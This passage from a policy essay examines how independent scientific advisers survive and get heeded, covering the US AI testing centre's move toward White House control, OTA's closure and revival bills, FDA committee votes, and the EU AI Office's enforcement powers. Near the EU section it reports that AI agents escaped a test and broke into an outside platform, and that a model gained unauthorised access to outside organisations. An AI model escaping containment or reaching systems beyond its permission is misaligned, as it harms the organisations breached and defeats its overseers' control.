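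Most of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had rivals to criticise. There is also some public evidence that the centre's role was limited. According to Transformer, the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about the models released that summer list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported problems privately, so this is better evidence of how visible its work had become than of its skill.

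### Towards the White House

On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre then received its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name had no obvious effect on its work.

A change in who supervised the centre mattered more. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Its sources were unnamed officials in the White House and the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the report without independently confirming it. In November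 two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre.

The two accounts agree on the direction of the move, but neither establishes whether all three officials have changed jobs. The informality is a problem because, without a published order, Congress can't tell whether Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross should answer for what the centre does.

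The administration has been equally reluctant to explain its testing framework, the detailed plan for the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the main AI companies had not seen the details before a White House briefing that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework.

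The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later refused to release key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This evidence is firmer than an anonymous briefing because the news site had seen the refusal letter. The dispute resembles the one over Garwin's report, which also began when a White House office withheld a technical document that outsiders thought the public should see.

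### What the centre could gain

Supporters of the new arrangement can point to the centre's lack of influence inside NIST. The White House was already making the important decisions about AI models in June, and a good test result at NIST did not affect them. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to those decisions. If one of the centre's testers is present when the president's staff next discuss blocking a model, the staff might at least know what the model can do.

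Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, which it badly needs. Staff in the White House could also see intelligence about hostile states more easily and learn which tests the president's advisers would find useful.

Distance from the head of government had not protected the centre much either. While it was formally part of NIST, it lost a director within days and had to stop publishing. It was therefore no longer an independent laboratory, and its defenders would be wrong to compare the new arrangement with one.

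The success of Eisenhower's advisers offers less support than it seems to for placing the US AI centre close to the president, because an office in the White House does not guarantee a hearing with him. Killian worked directly for a president who sought him out, whereas the centre's officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, who have to compete with other officials for the president's attention. Axios reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent disagreed over who should lead the response to dangerous models. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar" and set up a Super Intelligence Force.

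### What it could lose

Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that might embarrass the president or the AI companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Suppression is a more realistic worry because officials have already stopped the centre's reports. When the public can't see results, it is also much harder to find out whether anyone has changed them.

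The timing of White House involvement strengthens the critics' case. A senior Commerce official told The Information in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. If so, the centre was already under some White House supervision when it lost the right to publish, which Cairncross helped to remove. During the same months it had little say in the decision on Anthropic's models. It came under closer control without gaining noticeable influence, although a few months is a short trial.

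The move could also weaken the centre's testing. The centre is small, and if three senior people were in White House meetings, fewer would be left to design tests and supervise staff. Companies lend it models by agreement, and they might share less if they expected their test results to go straight to the people who impose export controls.

Presidents have removed unwelcome advisers before, as when George W. Bush changed the membership of his bioethics council in 2004. But the centre tests models that outsiders cannot, so no other American body could easily replace its findings if it stopped reporting them.

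Britain offers a more encouraging comparison. Andy Burnham chose to publish the UK AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026, though he risked little because the letter supported his policy. A report that contradicted the policy would better test his openness. But the institute has kept publishing its own evaluations since it moved to the Cabinet Office, which suggests that closeness to the head of government need not stop an advisory body from publishing.

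On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about the American centre. Its losses are fairly well documented, but it has not yet received the promised attention and money. This assessment could change if the White House restored the reports, appointed a director and asked Congress for a larger budget, none of which would require returning the centre to NIST's full control.

### Putting the centre in law

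Some legislators want to make the centre less dependent on the president's goodwill. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would establish the centre in statute with its current duties. The bill would raise its authorised funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. It would also require a study of whether the centre should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

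A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license the private organisations that audit AI models. According to Transformer, the draft ran into trouble because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December.

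Some members of the science committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with testing AI for dangers. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of secret work on nuclear weapons. Moving the centre there would bring it closer to national security officials without putting it in the White House.

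A statute would make the centre harder to abolish than Eisenhower's committee, which Nixon could end by leaving its seats empty. But a president could still dismiss the director or stop the centre's public reports unless Congress also protected the director and required regular publication. If the centre also had to report to Congress, with a classified section where necessary, it would have a second client with its own reasons to want the results.

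## Does neutrality protect a body from closure?

Bruce Bimber's theory explains how OTA won support in both parties, but Congress still closed it. Defenders of the neutrality strategy can argue that OTA would have closed sooner without it, while critics can argue that it left OTA with nobody who would fight hard to keep it open. OTA's history can't settle the argument, so a better test is to compare other bodies under similar pressure and see how the survivors differed.

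### The agencies that survived 1995

Congress had three other support agencies in 1995: the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office, and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office. The budgets and staff numbers below are approximate and are for fiscal 1995.

| | OTA | Congressional Budget Office | Congressional Research Service | GAO |
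|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | $22 million | $23 million | $60 million | $450 million |
| **Staff** | 190, probably including contractors | Just over 200 | 750 | More than 4,000 |
| **Main users** | Committee leaders | Committees, especially the budget committees | Every member and committee | Committees, and members when time allowed |
| **Routine duty in law** | None | Cost estimates for nearly all bills that committees approve | Research for members; summaries of bills | Audits; rulings on disputed federal contracts |
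| **Result for fiscal 1996** | Closed | $1.1 million more | About level | $75 million less |

Neutrality can't explain why only OTA closed, because the other three also served both parties. GAO was arguably the least neutral of the four, since it regularly recommended changes to government programmes.

Size is a more promising explanation. Congress cut more than three times OTA's entire budget from GAO, and GAO survived, whereas a much smaller cut eliminated OTA. But the Congressional Budget Office was about as small as OTA, and Congress increased its budget. The number of users is a weak explanation for the same reason. Every member would have noticed if the Congressional Research Service had stopped answering questions, but the Congressional Budget Office survived even though, like OTA, it worked mainly for committees.

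An explanation based on routine duties fits all four cases. A 1974 law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of almost every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate. Congress could not have closed CBO without changing how it handled budgets, but no stage of lawmaking depended on a report from OTA. *Fact Sheet: Office of Technology Assessment* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) says that some people saw OTA's work as "nice to have" rather than something Congress needed. It also quotes the Heritage Foundation, which called the work good and useful but argued that closing OTA "will make the job of eliminating other government functions far easier".

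The Congressional Budget Office had other advantages that year. Republicans needed it because they were demanding that President Clinton accept a balanced budget based on its figures. Their leaders had also chosen its new director, June O'Neill, whereas a board split evenly between the parties chose OTA's. A new majority may be more willing to keep an agency if it can appoint the head, so the even split that made OTA trustworthy could have made it less valuable to the Republicans. Routine duties are still the best single explanation, but the evidence for it comes largely from one small agency that the majority had several reasons to keep.

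The Republican-led House also withdrew support in early 1995 from 28 groups of members that shared staff and offices. These included the Democratic Study Group, which wrote research papers for Democrats, but also the Environmental and Energy Study Conference, which had members from both parties. OTA lasted several months longer and won a majority in the House, so neutrality probably improved its chances, though its founding law and its Senate supporters may also have helped.

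### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up technology assessment offices with OTA as a model. Most were far smaller than OTA, and their histories differ widely.

| Place | Office | Started | Funding and home | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 1989 | Charitable money at first; Parliament since 1993 | Permanent since 2001 |
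| Germany | Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag | 1990 | A research institute runs it under contract to parliament | Still operating |
| Netherlands | Rathenau Institute | 1986, under another name | Education ministry; attached to the national academy | Still operating |
| Denmark | Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | State grant | Lost its grant in 2012, to save money |
| Flanders | Institute Society and Technology | 2000 | Flemish Parliament | Closed at the end of 2012, also to save money |

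The Danish government and the Flemish Parliament closed their technology advisory bodies when European governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis, so these closures resemble OTA's. Neither gave bias as its reason. The Danish board survived as a private foundation that had to find paying clients for its projects.

The three lasting offices protected themselves in different ways. The British office is best known for four-page briefings, which any member of either House can read before a debate. In Germany, members from all the party groups normally agree on what to study, and a multi-year contract protects the office between renewals. The Dutch institute takes part in public debate and gives policy advice, whereas OTA had a rule against recommendations. The institute has lasted about 40 years, so recommending policy doesn't always lead to closure.

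The Danish case also tests a popular remedy for OTA's lack of supporters. Richard Sclove and others wanted an American successor to involve ordinary citizens, as several European offices did. Denmark's board was famous for its consensus conferences, at which a panel of citizens questioned experts and then wrote its own recommendations. Public participation may have improved the board's advice, but it didn't win the board strong enough support to save its grant.

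Five offices are too few to show which arrangement works best. The British office may have lasted because ordinary members found its briefings useful, or because it is cheap and part of Parliament's own services. But the Flemish office closed even though it was also cheap and belonged to its parliament.

### Lewis's study of American agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) uses a much larger sample. Of 426 federal agencies that the United States had created since 1946, it found that the government had closed 251 by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but the correct share is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier study had found that agencies were hardly ever closed, mainly because it looked only at those that already existed in 1923 and so missed any that were both created and closed later.

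Lewis counted an agency as closed if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone didn't count. By this rule, the US AI centre, now on its third name, would not count as closed.

He followed each agency year by year and used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate its risk of closure. The model starts with a baseline risk for agencies of a given age, then multiplies it by a factor for each of the agency's circumstances. The coefficient for an "unfriendly" president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, was 0.52. This multiplies the estimated risk by about 1.7 (*e*^0.52), an increase of roughly two-thirds.

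| Circumstance | Effect on the risk of closure |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | About 67% higher |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| War | About two and a half times as high |
| Created by statute instead of executive action | About half as high |
| Different party controls the House than at the agency's creation | No clear effect by itself |
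| Separate line in the federal budget, used as a measure of size | No clear effect |

The risk of closure was greatest when full control of government passed from one party to the other, which more than tripled it. Lewis also measured agencies' size by their actual budgets at creation and again found no clear effect. This counts against the idea that small agencies are generally easy to close, though a starting budget is a poor guide to an agency's size decades later.

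The results don't explain OTA's closure well. A statute had created OTA, and different parties controlled Congress and the presidency in 1995, both of which were associated with a lower risk of closure. Control of the House had switched parties, but Lewis found no clear effect from that alone. The president's party mattered less than usual because OTA belonged to Congress. Clinton vetoed the first version of the bill that closed OTA, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before finishing the rest of the budget. The Congressional Research Service notes that he later signed an identical version.

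The study also provides no direct evidence about neutrality, which Lewis did not measure. He left out research institutions and agencies whose sole function was advice, which excludes the RAC, the bioethics commissions, and probably most bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. His percentages should not be applied to them.

The legal finding probably applies to bodies such as the bioethics council that President Obama dissolved, because a president does not need Congress's approval to close a commission created by executive order. Political turnover also threatens such commissions. In Britain, between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them.

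The RAC is an exception, since it survived under presidents of both parties without a statute of its own. The NIH Guidelines gave it regular work, but its short-lived successor, NExTRAC, had none of this kind. Regular work can evidently protect a committee even when only an agency's own rules require it.

### Technical committees in the 2025 cuts

The 2025 cuts to federal advisory committees are a recent test of whether neutrality protects a body from closure. The White House named several committees in an order that February, and agencies closed many more on their own authority. If nearly all of the roughly 160 closures were of committees that no statute required, the administration closed more than a third of all such committees.

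Some of the committees advised on subjects with an obvious political side, such as foreign aid and health equity. Others did technical work that both parties could use. The Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, a group of outside economists, helped government statisticians measure the economy. The Commerce Department closed it in early 2025, saying it had fulfilled its purpose, although measuring the economy is a permanent task. The committee on hospital infections that Hilary Babcock sat on also closed, after more than 30 years of writing guidelines.

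Routine work did not protect the infection committee from closure. Hospitals used its guidelines, but no law required the health department to keep producing them. By contrast, federal law ties insurance coverage for vaccines to the vaccine committee's recommendations, so closing that committee would have disrupted coverage. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. kept the committee but replaced its members. A duty written into law can therefore keep a committee in existence while making its seats more valuable to political leaders.

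Neutrality still offers some protection. A committee known for favouring one party would have been even easier to close, and neutral experts can find defenders in Congress or the courts. But officials who want fewer committees have little reason to spare one merely because nobody objects to its work.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could restart the office by funding it. The Congressional Research Service found no bill to restore funding in the four years after 1996. In 2001 Rush Holt, the physicist who later defended OTA's missile defence reports, proposed $20 million a year and attracted 87 co-sponsors. A second attempt in 2003 had 65. Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator from Nebraska, proposed $25 million a year in 2007. None of these bills got out of committee.

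OTA's supporters then began asking for less. Between 2011 and 2018 they tried several times to add start-up money, usually $2.5 million, to spending bills, and the House refused each time. The 2016 vote was 179 to 223. In 2018 the free-market R Street Institute also called for OTA's return, so the idea still had support on the right.

The best chance to restore OTA came in 2019, when a bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended it and House appropriators set aside $6 million. But Congress had also commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on how government works. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020),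 the final spending law contained nothing for OTA but gave GAO another $40 million, some of it for science and technology staff.

Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, said Congress had chosen to do without OTA for about 25 years, which raised doubts about whether it would sustain a new one. This political concern is reasonable, but it meant that OTA's absence counted against restoring it. The panel had not evaluated whether restoring OTA would give Congress better advice.

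### GAO's science and technology team

GAO had meanwhile become OTA's main successor. Its science and technology team was projected to reach 175 people in 2025, more than the 140 first planned and more than OTA was legally allowed to employ. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), and it had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Senior GAO officials also act as "ambassadors" to members who don't lead a committee, the group OTA had largely neglected.

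The team produces far fewer long studies than OTA did. Even if all 32 assessments date from 2019 or later, it has averaged about five a year, while OTA produced more than 20 full reports in a good year. The comparison is a little unfair because the team also does other work, including audits. McCord's more serious criticism was that GAO is designed to look back at what agencies have done, while technology assessment has to look ahead. The 2019 review also found disagreement over whether GAO's assessments were as good as OTA's.

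But the team is better protected than OTA was, because it belongs to an agency that Congress can't easily do without. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, after GAO had found that the Trump administration was unlawfully withholding money. Congress kept GAO's budget flat in the final law. A standalone body might not have survived a similar attempt, though GAO's managers could still shrink the team to protect their auditors.

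### The 2026 bill

Bills to revive OTA continued after 2019 but lost support. The Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), which advocates restoring the office, counts 31 co-sponsors for the 2021–22 bill and 11 for the next one, with only Democrats as sponsors. In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for $6 million to reopen it.

The effort became bipartisan again on 29 October 2026, when Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had helped draft the Great American AI Act, joined four Democrats in introducing it. Three weeks later, *Coalition Letter* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, asked the leaders of both parties to restart OTA. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass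 it first.

Erica Goldman addressed the danger of a second closure in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists published on the day the bill appeared. She argues that OTA eventually earned the trust of both parties but closed because "too few members ever used it". She cites research that found advice must be relevant to its users as well as credible and fair, and that trying to improve one of these qualities often weakens another. In her account, OTA distanced its board from its studies to gain trust, but never became relevant enough to most members.

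Congress's requests for studies after OTA closed give her some support. Congress requested about 22 studies from the National Academies in a typical two-year Congress and 59 in 1997–98, but the number had returned to normal by 2001–02. If members had badly missed OTA's long reports, they might have kept ordering substitutes. But the Academies' studies were slow, and members may have wanted the informal help that OTA's staff used to give, so the fall in requests is weak evidence about demand for that help.

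An earlier, 2019 version of the revival bill tried to increase demand for the office's work. It would have let any member request a study and let staff brief members or help with draft laws without waiting for the board's approval. The office would have gained many more users, but also more requests from individual members hoping to embarrass the other party. It would have had to choose among requests using set criteria, which would have put more pressure on its director than the old system of bipartisan requests did.

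The 2019 bill would not have required Congress to get anything from the office before passing a law. Lawmakers could add a modest requirement, such as a short technical note from the office on each major technology bill, which would give them a regular reason to use it. The office would need enough staff to write the notes on time, but $6 million would pay for only a fraction of the office that Congress closed in 1995.

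## Does advice need legal force to be followed?

A law could require a new congressional office to write a note on every technology bill, but it could not make Congress act on the note. People disagree about how much this weakness matters. Some think officials ignore advice whenever doing so has no consequences for them. Officials are short of time, and the people who would lose from a change usually have lobbyists. Supporters of this view can point to NIH, which could withhold grants, and to the National Commission, whose proposals the health secretary had to answer by a deadline.

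Others think officials more often lack reliable information than the will to use it. Officials will often act on useful information if it comes from someone they trust while a decision is still open. Compulsion can backfire, because people threatened with a penalty may do only what the rule literally requires.

For advice about a technology to be followed, an official usually has to accept it, and then a company or laboratory has to change what it does. Legal force might matter much more for the company than for the official.

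### How often officials follow advice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug, but the votes do not bind the agency. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA then did. Almost three-quarters of the 376 meetings were about whether to approve a product for the first time. The committees held 759 meetings in that period and voted at 404 of them (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*).

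The FDA's final action matched the committee's advice in 78% of cases. When the two differed, the FDA was stricter three times out of four. It departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided, and more often on the safety of medical products than on new approvals. Media coverage and speeches by members of the public were not clearly associated with whether the FDA followed the advice.

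Congress's auditor, GAO, has a similar record and cannot force agencies to follow its recommendations. For most of the past decade, it has counted roughly three-quarters of them as implemented when it checked after four years. This figure probably overstates GAO's influence, because GAO itself decides whether an agency has done enough, and it counts a minor correction to an agency's records as much as the reform of a large programme. It also shows agencies its drafts, so they can argue against proposals they dislike. And agencies must tell Congress in writing how they have responded, which gives GAO's advice some legal backing, much as the National Commission's had.

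### Why agreement does not prove influence

Advisers influence a decision only if the agency would otherwise have decided differently. Experts and officials often agree because they have read the same evidence, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) helps illustrate this difficulty. The study recorded whether the FDA approved new prescription drugs within a year of committee votes held between 2010 and 2021.

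| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Not approved within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 | 22 | 149 |
| Against | 8 | 58 | 66 |

The FDA followed the committees' votes on 185 of the 215 drugs, or 86%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the committees favoured 69% of the drugs and the FDA approved 63%. If they had decided independently, they would both have favoured about 43% of the drugs (0.69 × 0.63) and both have decided against about 11% (0.31 × 0.37), so they would have agreed about 55% of the time.

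The difference between 55% and 86% is too large to be luck. But the figures cannot show whether the votes influenced the FDA or whether the FDA and its advisers drew the same conclusions from the same clinical trials. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The negative votes may have caused the longer wait, or weak evidence may have led to both.

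The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. It consulted its committees less often over the period, and when it later approved a drug that a committee had voted against, it usually did so without consulting the committee again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, offers one interpretation, which is that the FDA uses committees to make its decisions look legitimate and avoids them when a reversal would be controversial. In Carol Weiss's terms, that would be advice as justification. The pattern fits this interpretation but does not prove what officials intended.

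The FDA's readiness to follow united committees is slightly better evidence of influence, since a strong vote ought to carry more weight than a split one. But committees also tend to unite when the evidence is clear, and clear evidence would persuade the FDA anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case where FDA staff stated their view before the meeting, the committee disagreed, and the agency changed its mind.

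### Experiments with mayors and legislators

Experiments avoid this problem. If researchers randomly choose which officials receive some information, and those officials then act differently from the rest, the information is very probably the reason.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies evaluating public policies. The officials were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued larger studies more but, on average, did not mind whether the research came from a rich country or a poor one.

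The other experiment tested whether information changed policy. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters is effective. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, although nobody required the mayors to act. *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, lists the national confederation of municipalities as a partner. Mayors already knew the confederation, so its involvement may have made them trust the findings more.

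American state legislators also respond to information. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) describes an experiment in a Southern legislature. Zelizer worked there for a caucus (a group of members with a shared interest) and randomly chose which legislators would receive research about pending bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer recalls meeting with about 75 of them for briefings. The briefings changed some legislators' positions on the bills.

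The effect also spread beyond the people briefed. Zelizer (2019, *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*) reports that legislators take cues from one another, so changing one member's mind can change others' too. An adviser with a small staff may therefore not need to meet every legislator, which helps explain how OTA could have had some influence while dealing mainly with committee leaders.

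It also seems to matter who delivers the information. *Limits of Lobbying* covers four more experiments, run in two states between 2016 and 2018. A non-partisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This supports the case for neutral analysis, but the experiments took place in different legislative sessions, so the messenger may not have been the only difference.

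Both the mayors and the legislators got the information when they could use it. The bills were pending, and a mayor could send letters without waiting for anyone else. The experiments provide less evidence on whether advisers have to meet officials in person, because Zelizer's legislators received the research in a personal briefing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the meeting.

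### Cities that ignored their own results

Officials do not always use good information, even when they have helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied 30 American cities that had worked with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people. The cities ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted what they had tested.

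They had done so in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the results made surprisingly little difference. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the breakdown:

| Result of the city's trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The change appeared to make things worse | 25% |
| It appeared to help, but the result was not statistically significant | 25% |
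| It helped, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |

Cities adopted 38% of the changes whose effects ranked in the top third by size and 17% of those in the bottom third. That difference was not statistically significant either, but 73 trials are too few to rule out a moderate preference for changes that worked better.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. New messages were much less likely to last. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia rather than cost, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. A city will keep sending an improved standard letter every year, but someone has to remember to schedule a new one. The experts and practitioners they asked to predict the results had expected evidence to matter more.

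The study randomised the trials but not the cities' later decisions, so it cannot prove that existing routines caused adoption. Still, the result fits the Congressional Budget Office's survival in 1995, when its estimates were a routine part of lawmaking.

### Why frontier AI is a harder case

The people in these studies could act on the advice easily, and few had a strong reason to resist it. Reminder letters, for example, bring a mayor more tax revenue. By contrast, if a test showed that a new AI model could break into company networks, officials might ask the developer to delay its release. The developer would lose sales, and it would have the money and technical knowledge to dispute the test.

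Most governments also have no routine decision that such a test could inform. The FDA's committees need no power of their own because the FDA has to decide whether to approve each drug, and a company may not sell a drug without approval. If a committee persuades the agency's officials, the company has to accept their decision. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could persuade every minister that a model is dangerous, and the company could still release it.

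The experiments also gave officials evidence that someone had already obtained. With frontier AI, companies hold much of the evidence, and advisers have to obtain it before they can give advice. Even a government eager to listen could therefore need legal force to get that evidence.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Union has given legal powers to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the serious, large-scale dangers that the law calls "systemic risks". These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now make a developer do four things:

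- provide information and documents;
- give access to a model so that the office can evaluate it;
- take measures to reduce a risk;
- restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect these powers.

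The European Commission regards fines and recalls as a last resort. It prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which the office's staff talk with a company about its safety practices. It has held these talks since 2025 and expected to hold more after August. The office therefore still relies heavily on cooperation, but a company that stops cooperating now faces penalties.

### Technical staff

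The AI Office has fewer testers than its powers might suggest. In mid-2026 it employed more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) takes these figures from an answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

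Either figure is less than half the technical staff of the British institute, which has no regulatory work. In a report cited by Lawfare, the policy group Pour Demain considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Staff numbers matter because a right to evaluate a model is useful only if someone can do the evaluation. The office could hire outside experts for this, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

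### The scientific panel

The AI Office also has its own advisory body, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most of the members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission has to publish their declarations of interest.

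The panel has a stronger legal position than most advisory committees. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If a majority of members believe a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the office a "qualified alert". The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. A panel member working on an assigned task can also ask the office to demand information from a company, if at least a third of the panel agrees.

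Two weeks is much shorter than the 240 days the US health secretary had to respond to the National Commission, but the duty is weaker in other ways. The office has to give the panel reasons if it refuses to demand information, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The two weeks begin only once the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more evidence before accepting it as complete. The panel's opinions are normally public, except where publication would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. That exception could cover much of what the panel writes about unreleased models.

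### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

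During the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

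OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the Euronews report. This is the clearest evidence so far that legal power adds something to voluntary access, because the office could legally demand more when the voluntary documents fell short.

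The scientific panel had some influence on what the office asked. On 9 October it held a special meeting about the incidents, and it has since contributed questions to the requests. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether the breaches affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. This account comes from the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which does not identify the questions the panel proposed, so it is hard to tell how much the panel changed the requests.

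The Commission does not appear to have published the companies' answers. By early December it had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers, and there was no public sign that it had required a company to hand over a model for testing.

The case may also have exposed a gap in the law, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office could have weaker rights over unreleased models than the British institute gets by asking. The Commission can reply that the Act applies to some work before release, since developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

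### Legal power and voluntary testing compared

The British and European bodies have different strengths.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| **Track record** | Since 2023 | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| **Technical staff** | More than 100 | Most of just over 40 in the safety unit |
| **Access to models** | By agreement with the company | Can demand access, though lawyers dispute how far this covers testing before release |
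| **Main public results so far** | Its own tests of named models | Formal questions to companies |
| **Power over a model's release** | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Voluntary testing is well ahead on published results. But the British institute has had three years to build up its staff and relationships with companies, while the AI Office has had enforcement powers for four months. The EU also began with a different task, asking companies for a full account of their own failures, which is the information they have most reason to withhold from a voluntary tester.

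Legal power could make companies less candid in other ways. A company that faces a fine will want its lawyers to check every answer, and its engineers may stop mentioning problems that nobody has asked about. The Commission's preference for informal talks suggests it sees this danger. But companies may share more in those talks because they know a formal request could follow. It will take several cases to see which effect is stronger, and outsiders will be able to judge only if the Commission publishes enough about the companies' answers.

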